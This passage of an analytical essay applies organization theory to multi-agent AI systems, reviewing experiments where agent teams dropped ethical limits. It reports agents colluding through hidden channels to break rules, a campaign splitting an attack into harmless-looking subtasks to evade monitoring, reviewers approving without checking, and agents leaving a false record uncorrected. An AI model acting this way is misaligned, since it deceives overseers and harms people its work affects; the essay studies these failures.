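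Williamson therefore expected control loss even in a firm where everyone shares the leader's aims. Better pay would not prevent it, because a surveyor who cares deeply about the forty-year plan will still map the wrong street if a manager passed down the wrong name.

A firm can reduce its number of levels by having each manager direct more people. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager directs ten people, and four if each directs five. If the fraction of the intention preserved from one level to the next, a, is 0.9, three levels preserve 81% of it overall and four preserve 73%. But a manager with five subordinates can spend more time with each, and if that raises a above about 0.93, the firm with four levels preserves more of the intention.

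The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed the assumption that nobody repairs earlier losses, arguing in 1980 that effective monitoring could stop errors from accumulating. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than the original it was made from. They are right about a message that travels along a single chain. But a director who visits the street herself, or an inspector who compares the map with the original specification, does not depend on the chain. The Forest Service's inspectors didn't depend on it either. If such checks restored three quarters of what each step loses, each step would keep 97.5% of the intention, and five levels would keep about 90% instead of 66%.

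The formula is useful for thinking about depth but hard to test, because nobody has a good way to measure what share of an intention a subordinate has carried out.

### Which problems go up, and who decides them

A manager does not have to check everything if her subordinates bring her the problems they cannot solve. The economist Luis Garicano built his 2000 theory of the *knowledge hierarchy* on this idea. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to people who know about rarer ones. Learning to solve rare problems takes a lot of time and effort, so an organization gains by having only a few people do it and keeping routine cases away from them.

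Suppose each of the agency's repair crews meets one problem a day and solves a share q of them alone. The crews take the rest to a manager, who spends h days on each. One manager can then support 1/(h(1 − q)) crews. If crews solve 80% of their problems and each question takes a quarter of a day, the manager can support 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20 crews. Training the crews to solve 90% would raise this to 40. Halving the time per question would have the same effect, although Garicano showed that when communication takes less time, an organization may choose to teach its workers less and let them ask more.

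The last result seems to favour systems with one capable orchestrator and many cheap workers, since AI models can exchange messages almost for free. But in Garicano's theory, workers know when a problem is beyond them, as a crew does when it cannot open a valve. An AI worker may misunderstand a question and still return a confident answer. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal.

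If supervisors can't rely on exceptions being reported to them, they have to check routine work too. Suppose the manager in the example also spends a tenth of a day checking each problem that a crew believes it has solved. Her time per crew rises from 0.05 to 0.13 days, and she can support only seven crews instead of twenty.

Managers who examine little of the work may also decide less than the organization chart suggests. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Suppose the agency's director has the right to approve every project but has time to study only 20 of 100 proposals. For 60 of the others, her engineers know which option is best, and she accepts their recommendation. Nobody knows enough about the last 20, so the agency does nothing. She signs all 80 approvals,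 but the engineers have in effect decided 60 of them.

The manager accepts the engineers' advice because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. Their real authority therefore depends on how close their interests are to hers. Aghion and Tirole also found that closer supervision would give the engineers less reason to investigate, because she would overrule them more often if she studied more proposals.

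That drawback may disappear with AI workers, whose effort need not depend on whether the orchestrator uses their findings. But the gap between formal and real authority remains. The orchestrator in Lan and colleagues' research system makes the final decision on every hypothesis but relies heavily on its workers' reports. It regains some real authority when it opens a cited source itself.

### Failures of information and of motive

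In *Why Organizations Fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2016) sort large organizational failures by whether members did not want to act in the organization's interest or did not know how to. Many of their cases involve both problems.

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, FBI agents had to divide their time between solving the crimes assigned to them and working with colleagues to find wider patterns. The bureau gave field offices much freedom and was good at solving individual crimes, but Garicano and Rayo blame this decentralization for its failure to connect warnings of an attack. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. The 9/11 Commission found that the managers he addressed did not see his memo until after the attacks.

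Subordinates may also hide information deliberately. Some do it to protect themselves, as in the cover-up of a large London trading scandal that Garicano and Rayo discuss. Others do it to protect the boss, who can't be blamed for something she never knew. Garicano and Rayo suggest that officials kept a US president ignorant of details of the interrogation programme that became a public controversy in 2014. In such a case, the leader may not mind that information is lost between levels.

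Other failures happen without any bad motive. After a merger, two groups of employees may use the same words for different things. During Spain's savings-bank crisis, some people held jobs that did not suit their talents.

Garicano and Rayo treat these histories as "parables", not evidence of cause. They chose firms that had failed, and hindsight can make bad luck look like bad design. To guard against picking only cases that suited them, they also applied their framework to the ten largest American bankruptcies. Their division is still useful for diagnosing AI systems. A worker that misreads a brief and one that fakes a result may return the same wrong report, but the first needs a better brief and the second needs different training.

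### How teams of AI agents fail

The most widely used catalogue of failures in multi-agent AI systems comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025). They studied traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did during a task, and counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its objective. To check the categories, three people independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to label many more traces. The collection now covers 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

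The taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues named MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | The setup of the roles, task or process | An agent repeats steps it has already finished |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Communication and coordination between agents | A conversation restarts and loses its progress |
| Task verification | Checking of the result | Nobody properly checks an answer before the system returns it |

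*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case that shows how the third class arises. Agents working in sequence had to estimate the probability of an event. The later agents did not check whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, and the sequence ended with a confident forecast. In another case, agents criticized one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. An extra reviewer might have helped in the first case, but in the second the agents' reviews of one another caused the failure.

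The human agreement score covers only 15 traces, so it is weak evidence of how well a language model labelled the others. *MAESTRO* gave several AI judges the same final responses and correct answers, and the judges sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. The broad classes of failure are probably more reliable than precise counts of each kind.

MAST's list of failures also depends on the systems in its sample, whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different principals and hold private information. Three of those failures, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, do not arise there in the same form because they depend on a shared process. Other failures arise only when agents have separate principals or private information.

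A 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, compares the taxonomy with organization theory. It argues that any group of agents pursuing a goal, whether people or machines, has to solve a set of universal problems. One well-known list, by Phanish Puranam and colleagues, includes dividing the work, allocating it, motivating members to do it and giving them the information they need. According to the INSEAD paper, the failures in the 1,642 traces can be sorted "almost perfectly" into universal problems of this sort. The paper does not claim that the solutions are universal. Which ones will work depends on the agents and their working conditions, and researchers still have to discover them.

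The analogy is limited because broad categories such as "information" can cover almost any failure. Fitting agents' failures into these categories shows that organization theory has terms for them, but it is weak evidence that a manager's usual remedies would prevent them. A stronger test would be to add a remedy from human organizations, such as a supervisor who checks work, and measure the result.

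### Whether a central checker helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to that test. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a decentralized group, the agents debated. A centralized group had an orchestrator that checked its results, and a hybrid group had an orchestrator but also let workers talk to one another.

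The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test. The tests involved web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget. The nine models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns of reasoning | "Error amplification" |
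|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column shows the estimated extra computing work caused by coordination failures, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The independent agents failed 63% of their tasks and the single agent 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

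Orchestrators caught mistakes. In 16% to 25% of cases, a single agent left out an important fact it had already established, compared with about 8% for a centralized group. But coordination used up reasoning that could have gone into the task, and on average the centralized group did no better than one agent.

The results behind this average varied widely between tasks. An orchestrator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because workers could study regulation, company filings and operations separately. It cut the rate on Minecraft planning from 57% to 28%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. The group with an orchestrator assigned one worker to find the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

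A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why checking can matter so much when a job divides well. In this model, the whole job fails if any one worker's error goes uncorrected. Suppose five workers each have an independent 10% chance of error. Without a checker, the job fails 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If an orchestrator catches and corrects three in four errors, each worker's chance of an uncorrected error falls to 2.5%, and the job fails about 12% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the orchestrator misses the same errors that its workers make.

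The paper cites Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4 beside this result, but those figures measure something else. In the model, a group can't multiply one agent's chance of failure by more than its number of members. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used at most four agents, so the multiplier could be at most four, which is lower than both figures.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents and mixed strong models with weak ones on web research. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while a centralized group using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. All the agents shared a fixed budget, so each additional one left less for the rest. Human spans of control are similar in size but have a different cause. In the mixed groups, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This fits Aghion and Tirole's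 account, because if the orchestrator mostly accepts what its workers send, the quality of the decisions depends mainly on the workers.

### What AI delegation borrows from organization theory

Designers of agent systems have begun to use these ideas. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on organization theory in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for a framework in which people and AI agents delegate to one another. They have not tested the framework as a whole, so it is useful mainly for the questions it raises for designers.

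In a system of AI agents, span of control can refer to how many orchestrators the system needs for its workers, or to how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Both ratios depend on the task, because critical tasks justify narrower and more expensive supervision than routine ones.

Software developers already face the first problem, the limit on how many subordinates one manager can supervise. Tambe, Gao and colleagues, in *Managing the Machine*, quote the guidance for LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent systems, which warns that too many agents can overwhelm one supervisor and lead to poor decisions. The guidance recommends forming specialized teams in a hierarchy. This is the traditional remedy, and it brings back the loss between levels.

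Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation, where it means a difference in rank or experience so large that it hinders communication. A captain may assume that a junior pilot understands a vague instruction, and the junior pilot may be afraid to question it. Similarly, a capable orchestrator could give a worker a task too hard for it. The worker has no career to protect, but it might still accept the task because its training has made it too agreeable.

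Tomašev and colleagues think the *zone of indifference*, a close relative of Simon's zone of acceptance, is too wide in current AI agents, which mostly comply unless a request breaks a definite rule. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding can then pass from the first to the third without any of them stopping to ask about it. They want agents to question a permitted instruction when its context makes it doubtful.

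An agent's questions would take up a supervisor's time. In the repair-crew example, the manager's span falls from twenty to thirteen when crews ask about 30% of their problems instead of 20%. An agent that asks too often therefore increases the number of supervisors the organization needs.

Tomašev and colleagues say that delegation includes assigning authority and responsibility for a task as well as dividing up the work, which makes someone accountable for the result. They want stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade. But a worker that ends when it returns its report cannot answer for it later, so accountability has to stay with a person or firm that will still exist, usually the system's operator. The operator needs records that show who approved what.

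Tomašev and colleagues also borrow contingency theory, which holds that the best structure depends on the task and its surroundings. Kim and colleagues' results support this, since the same orchestrator arrangement nearly doubled success on one test and halved it on another.

### Which limits are human

Some limits on hierarchies come from human weaknesses. Managers get tired, employees hide bad news from the people who decide their promotions, and department heads protect their budgets. An orchestrator does not get tired, and its workers have no departments to defend. It can also send the original goal word for word to every worker at every level, which avoids the kind of error that turned an owl into a cat as people copied one another's drawings in Bartlett's experiment. A worker may still misinterpret the goal, but it does not have to rely on interpretations passed down through the levels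 above it.

Information is also lost whenever someone summarizes work for a reader who did not do it. Suppose ten workers each read 50,000 tokens of material and return a report of 1,000. The orchestrator reads 10,000 tokens instead of 500,000, which may be why it delegated the job, but the workers choose what those 10,000 tokens cover. If a worker omits a fact because it did not recognize that the fact mattered, the orchestrator cannot tell from the report that anything is missing.

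Kim and colleagues call the loss from compressing what a group knows into messages a "coordination tax". An extra level of orchestrators has to summarize summaries, so the loss can compound, as in Williamson's model, even if every agent is tireless and honest.

What a worker leaves out of its report matters less when someone can check the result without knowing how the worker reached it. A computer can verify a formal proof, for example, whatever the report omits. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify. A reviewer of such research may have to repeat part of the investigation. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that even good checks on every part cannot replace a check on the whole, because parts that each work as designed can still interact badly.

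Unlike the water agency, which can't go back over everything the surveyor did on Friday, the operator of an AI system can save every step a worker took and have a fresh agent examine them. Details left out of the worker's summary therefore need not be lost. But the examination takes computing time, the fresh agent may miss the same things the first worker missed, and it will also return a summary, which may leave out details.

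A person who supervises the system still gets tired, and reports may arrive faster than she can read them. She may also prefer not to know about problems, a motive that Garicano and Rayo found in human organizations. If the law holds her responsible only for what she knew, she has a reason to read a short, reassuring summary and leave the full record unread.

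## How acceptable tasks can add up to a harmful result

Even a supervisor who reads every report in full may find nothing wrong, because the harm may lie in how the tasks fit together. Suppose the water agency wants to spend less on repairs and receive fewer complaints. One analyst ranks streets by the cost of replacing their pipes, and another lists the districts whose residents complain least. A planner combines the lists and schedules the most expensive replacements in those districts last. If the streets affected are mostly poor and have old lead pipes, their residents will drink contaminated water for longer than anyone else. Nobody intended this, none of the three instructions mentions lead, and a reviewer who judged each task separately would probably approve all three.

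Each of these tasks is harmless alone. The harm comes from combining them, and none of the three members examined the combination. Simon's advice to divide a job where the connections between its parts are weak makes such harm easy to miss, because a connection that matters little for finishing the work may matter a great deal to the people the work affects.

Sometimes nobody looks at what the tasks add up to, as with the pipes. In other cases, a leader plans how the tasks will combine and hides this from the members.

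### The uranium plants at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a clear human case of a hidden purpose. The project ran three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, all three were built to separate the rare uranium-235 needed for a bomb from the more common uranium-238. Each plant used a different method, and partly processed material passed from one to another.

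At the Y-12 plant, 1,152 machines called calutrons separated uranium isotopes. About 10,000 young women operated them, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. They watched dials and adjusted knobs. Many had just left high school, and according to the Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018), their employers told them only that the work would be vital to the war effort.

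Ray Smith, the plant's historian, estimates that only about 100 of the more than 22,000 people at Y-12 knew they were working with uranium. These were the chemists, and even they could not use the word because it was classified. Knowing the material also did not tell them what it was for. Gladys Owens, a former operator who visited in 2004, told Smith that she had never known what she was doing. When he began to explain that her knobs had changed an electrical resistance, she said she still didn't know.

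Despite this ignorance, the operators did better than a group of scientists in a contest at Oak Ridge. The National Park Service suggests that the scientists overthought their adjustments and tried to fix problems themselves, while the operators told a supervisor. The plant thus worked much like Garicano's knowledge hierarchy. By 1945 it had produced 140 pounds of uranium-235, enough for one bomb.

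Most of the workers learned the purpose of their work from the news on 6 August 1945, the day the bomb fell on Hiroshima. One operator recalled that she was glad at first, because her boyfriend would be coming home. Then she thought about the people who had died and disliked the idea that she "had a part in it".

Hiding the purpose took constant effort, because people wondered about their work and talked. Several operators remembered inquisitive coworkers who suddenly disappeared from their jobs. Smith also describes a man who had to write down any talk he overheard about the project, with the speaker's name and the place, and mail it to the "ACME Finance Company". If he heard nothing all week, he sent a blank card. After the war he asked a meeting of early Oak Ridge residents whether anyone else had done this, and about half raised their hands.

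These are recollections and some details may be wrong, but they suggest a difference between human and AI workers. An AI system doesn't need informers, because an AI worker knows nothing about the rest of the job unless somebody tells it.

People have already hidden a purpose from AI workers by dividing up the work. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Anthropic's model, Claude, break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave these to other instances of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign while its parts looked harmless. As at Oak Ridge, someone other than the workers knew what the tasks were for.

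### The problem of many hands

When thousands of tasks produce a result, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the *problem of many hands*. In a modern state, so many officials contribute to decisions in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Thompson rejects two common ways of assigning blame. One is to blame whoever is at the top. But a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and the search for other responsible people often stops (Thompson 2014, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*). The other is to blame only the organization, which makes all its members equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

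Thompson would rather judge each person by two tests: whether something she did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted freely and knew what she was doing. Both tests need care in an organization, where people often say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that this is often true, because organizations can replace most of their members. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every replacement, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same.

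Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who gives a drilling crew strong reasons to finish quickly should know that somebody will probably neglect safety, so she is partly responsible for the crew's mistake even if she did not foresee that particular one.

By these tests, an operator at Y-12 helped to produce the bomb but had a good excuse for not knowing it, since other people worked hard to keep her ignorant. An AI worker that is given only its brief is in a similar position and is even easier to replace. Thompson wrote about human officials, and whether an AI model can be morally responsible is a separate question. But his point about executives applies directly to the people who run AI systems. If they know that such systems tend to lose ethical limits when they divide up work, they cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee which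 worker would lose one.

Thompson argues that the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis may be greater than the individual faults can account for, even after everyone has received a fair share of the blame. He proposes naming people in advance to monitor how the organization is set up and change it when necessary. They should be independent and know the organization well, which is hard because those who know it best usually have friends inside it.

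Investigators also need to find out who did what. Thompson criticizes the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals. A reformer can't tell whose job to change from phrases in its report such as "information was not shared". The operator of an AI organization has an advantage, because saved records can show which agent left something out. The operator must still determine whether the fault lies with the agent, the brief it received or the person who designed the system.

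### One model alone and in an organization

Somebody had planned the combined result at Oak Ridge and in the espionage campaign. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether AI organizations would produce harmful results that nobody had planned. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to organizations built from the same model, so that any difference would come from how the agents were arranged and not from the model's training. Most of their results concern Claude Opus 4.1.

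Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, which had to write a business proposal for a client. Each task was based on conduct that a US federal agency had punished, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests or the false accounts at Wells Fargo. The consultancy had managers, specialists and "interns" with narrow jobs such as searching the web. They emailed one another in rounds, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate the consultants' discussion before writing.

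The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager divided the job into tickets for coding agents. The agents worked on shared files and had to get a colleague's approval for what they wrote. In one task, the team built a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which misinformation tended to attract more views. In the other, it built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

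The researchers tested the two programs on new data. They scored the proposals by averaging ratings from seven AI models on two scales from 1 to 7. One scale measured business value, and the other, which they named the ethics score, measured how closely a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. They do not claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

With Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy, their average ethics score was 2.92 points lower, nearly half the range of the scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received very high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals.

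The researchers also checked whether the AI graders were merely rewarding cautious language. People rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, and were told to judge what each proposal would do if a company followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Both groups rated single agents higher, but the gap was smaller in the human ratings. The human raters were paid crowdworkers, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so there is no way to tell how much they would have disagreed with one another.

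In the bank task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and says that its most profitable customers are often poor or from minority communities, because they refinance their loans and pay late fees. The single agent refused to target these customers and suggested fairer loans and lessons in managing money. The organization proposed to find postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, offer loans there with refinancing every 18 months, and present its financial education events as a community service while using them to find borrowers. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the organization averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

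The business scores may make the organizations' advantage look larger than it would to a real client. Graders were instructed to mark down a proposal that replaced the client's problem with a "more generic or ethical problem", so an agent that refused to exploit borrowers would lose business points for the same decision that raised its ethics score. This instruction does not affect the ethics scores or the human ratings.

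### Dropped limits and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts to find out why the organizations behaved differently, and found two main causes. One was that limits on the whole job disappeared when a manager divided it. If a subtask's instructions didn't mention an ethical constraint, the agent assigned to it usually ignored the constraint. Consultants with broad roles raised concerns, but those asked only to search the web or project the client's income went ahead. A single agent, which saw the whole problem, almost always discussed the ethics explicitly.

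The same thing happened in the news task. The single agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while the software team relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

In one of these runs, an agent on the team promised in the documentation to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent. The task allowed at most 5%, so both failed. The ranking code may have been a mistake. For example, the agent that wrote it might have thought the program was meant to find suspicious articles, not make recommendations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that poor coordination can look like bad ethics, but either would do the same harm to its victims.

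The second cause was that agents who noticed a problem could not get the others to act on it. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored and then excluded those who sent emails about ethics or refused to take part. As a result, the director who wrote the final proposal heard mostly from agents who had gone along with the plan.

Sometimes the organization used an objection to protect the plan. In the bank task, some agents raised ethical concerns, and the organization responded with a section in the final proposal on documentation that would help defend the bank against regulators. Shen and colleagues link this to the agents' training to be helpful, which made them more inclined to add a warning to a colleague's harmful idea than to reject it.

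These causes were inferred from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself. One could test them directly by copying the ethical limits into every subtask and seeing whether the gap closed. This would take little effort, but Shen and colleagues do not report doing it.

### Whether another structure, reviewers or a newer model would help

Reorganizing the consultancy made little difference. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of it, which had from 3 to 16 agents and differed in their roles and in who could email whom. Some had a hierarchy, some sent everything through a central agent, some were flat, and some had random connections. Hierarchies and central agents slightly lowered both scores.

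The agents' instructions mattered more. The researchers told some agents to ignore ethics and varied their proportion. Organizations with more agents on ordinary instructions scored higher on ethics and lower on business. Mixed organizations were never among the best trade-offs between the two scores. Adding a few agents told to ignore ethics made the proposals less ethical without a matching business gain.

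In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, while a single agent scored about 0.95. Most of the drop therefore came from splitting the work between even two agents, and adding more agents made less difference.

Reviewers did not reliably help either. Every coding agent needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked for approval from a colleague who had written a more balanced algorithm. The colleague approved it without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can even do harm, because each agent may assume that ethics is another agent's job. They conclude that simple review does not close the gap, but they studied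 only this approval system and did not compare teams with and without it. They leave separate monitoring agents to future work.

Using a newer model helped much more, though not everywhere. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much higher or lower the organizations scored than single agents on scales from 0 to 1, after adjusting for differences between the consultancy tasks.

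| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, both the ethics gap and the business advantage nearly disappeared in the consultancy and in the sepsis task. Much of what Opus 4.1 organizations gained for their clients may therefore have come from proposals that a more careful model would not make. In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the team remained as far behind as before. Even with Opus 4.5, a few proposals in the car-plant and election tasks received very low ethics scores, which the averages hide.

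Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps, but OpenAI's GPT models showed small ones or none. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in an organization, so its score had little room to fall. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its organizations did worse on business than the model did alone. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models by OpenAI's published principles instead of Anthropic's, they found differences in only some tasks, including the bank's.

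The most important limit is that the researchers built a conflict between profit and ethics into every task. In the software tasks, a team could not fully satisfy both. This is a reasonable test of whether organizations can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary work, where the best plan for a client may harm nobody.

Shen and colleagues have also softened their claim. The first version of the paper, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported greater misalignment "across all settings". The revised title replaces "are" with "can be", which better fits the results for Opus 4.5 and the GPT models. Although the experiment is poor evidence that organizations are usually less aligned than single agents, it is good evidence that safety tests on a single agent are not enough to clear an organization built from it.

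Researchers have found other ways that groups of well-behaved agents can go wrong. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied one of these, the pressure to agree with a majority, in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*.

### An informal test with a false record

Dividing work can also leave an organization with false beliefs. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company that repairs customers' equipment. Five agents ran its operations, finance, customer relations, engineering, and risk and compliance. They had to deal with a medical customer's outage as evidence arrived over several rounds. If the outage lasted beyond a certain time, the company had to open a review and consider giving the customer a credit.

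A decision to hold an approval had helped cause the delay. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning that decision. The engineering agent relied on the finance agent's note and described only the order of events. The operations agent read the engineering agent's note and changed the job's status to "monitoring". Each note was a reasonable summary for its writer's role, but by the sixth round the company's shared account no longer included the cause.

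Decisive evidence reached all five agents in about the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. The billing system ended up showing that the clock had stopped in time, although the outage had lasted long enough to require the review. A single agent in the same simulation did not make this mistake. Pressure from the company's leaders seemed to have no effect.

The post is much weaker evidence than Shen and colleagues' experiment. It does not report how often the failure occurred, and its author tried several other set-ups first. The agents stayed honest when the test looked like an invitation to cover something up, when their instructions told them to revise outdated explanations, and when the serious evidence was easy to see. The author changed the simulation until the failure appeared, which shows that it could happen but not that it was likely.

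Some of the unsuccessful set-ups also suggest remedies. When every agent could read and edit the same lasting memo, the agents behaved like a group working on one document, and the failure did not appear. The author regarded this as a flaw in the test, but an operator who wanted an accurate record might use the same arrangement. The author instead suggests an agent whose job is to track the true state of affairs. Both ideas would give somebody a view of how the parts fit together, which the five agents lacked.

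### What a worker could do about it

The way a human organization divides its work doesn't fully determine what it does, because employees also do things outside their job descriptions. An analyst at the water agency might mention her list of quiet districts to a colleague at lunch and learn that those districts have the lead pipes. If her manager ignored her warning, she could resign or call a newspaper. An AI worker with one task and no outside contacts can do very little of this.

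| What a human employee can do | Whether such an AI worker can do it |
|---|---|
| Refuse the task | Yes, if the brief contains enough to show what is wrong |
| Object to the person who assigned it | Yes, in its report, which the orchestrator may ignore |
| Ask what the task is for | Only if the system lets workers ask questions |
| Compare notes with colleagues | No |
| Resign | Only by refusing its one task |
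| Tell a regulator or a journalist | No |
| Learn the result later and speak out | No, because it has ended |

Such a worker can therefore mainly refuse or object, and both depend on what it knows. The Y-12 operators had the same difficulty, since nobody could object to building a bomb without knowing she was helping to build one. An AI worker may have less information than they did, because an operator could at least see the size of the plant and notice when a coworker disappeared.

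An AI worker's refusal also disrupts an organization less than a human's. When an engineer resigns, her employer loses her knowledge and has to find and train a replacement. An orchestrator can start another worker at once, perhaps with a brief that leaves out whatever prompted the refusal. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the other agents stopped writing to the agents that refused and finished the proposal without replacing them.

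People do not always use their greater freedom well. Thousands worked at Oak Ridge without its purpose becoming generally known, and many Wells Fargo employees opened false accounts. Human employees may fear losing their pay, but AI workers need not, so they might object more often if their training made them speak up readily. Still, any member of a large human organization that is doing harm might talk about it, a risk that an AI organization made of isolated workers does not face.

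Giving workers outside contacts would not automatically fix this. Anderson describes recent incidents in which agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate and used them to help one another break the rules. So far there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. The agents most likely to find the hidden channels were probably those already looking for ways to cheat, so the lack of reporting may reveal little about how other agents would behave. But OpenAI, whose agents were involved in the largest of these incidents, believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator had made them more willing to defer to other agents.

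A safer arrangement might let each worker contact only one person outside the chain of command, such as the overseer Thompson would appoint. The worker would still need to know enough about the job to recognize a problem. The overseer would need enough time to read the messages and the authority to stop the work.

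## What changes when members can be copied

When a water agency's best surveyor retires, the agency loses her skill and has to advertise the job, choose among strangers, train one of them and wait years for him to become as good as she was. An operator whose AI worker does a job well can start a thousand copies of it almost at once. Much of the cost and conflict in human organizations exists because people can't be copied.

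### What copying removes

| Problem for a human employer | What copying changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring people whose ability is uncertain | The operator can test one instance and run more of the same | Every copy has any fault that the test missed |
| Training each recruit | Developers train the model once | Each copy uses computing capacity |
| Scarcity of talented people | The operator can run the best model in every post | The best model may still be bad at some tasks |
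| Loss of skill when people leave | The skill stays in the model | What a worker learned during its task is lost unless somebody saved it |
| Employees who are hard to replace and can demand more | Any copy can replace another | The company that owns the model may be hard to replace |

Copying also makes deeper training affordable. Suppose it costs $20,000 to train one surveyor and $1 million to teach a model the same job. Training the model then costs as much as training fifty surveyors. With 5,000 copies, the model's training costs $200 per copy, so its developers could afford to teach it far more than an employer would teach one person.

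*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models how copying affects bargaining power. In its worked example, twelve human specialists earn 4.15 units each while nobody can copy their skills. Firms then gain access to AI agents about as capable as the average worker, and can run any number for 1 unit each. The specialists all keep their jobs, but their pay falls to 2.90 units because the copies increase output and lower its price.

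Some of the lost bargaining power may pass to the model's owner. An agency can survive the resignation of one surveyor, but if it relies on copies of a single rented model, the owner could withdraw them all at once.

### Patel's automated firm

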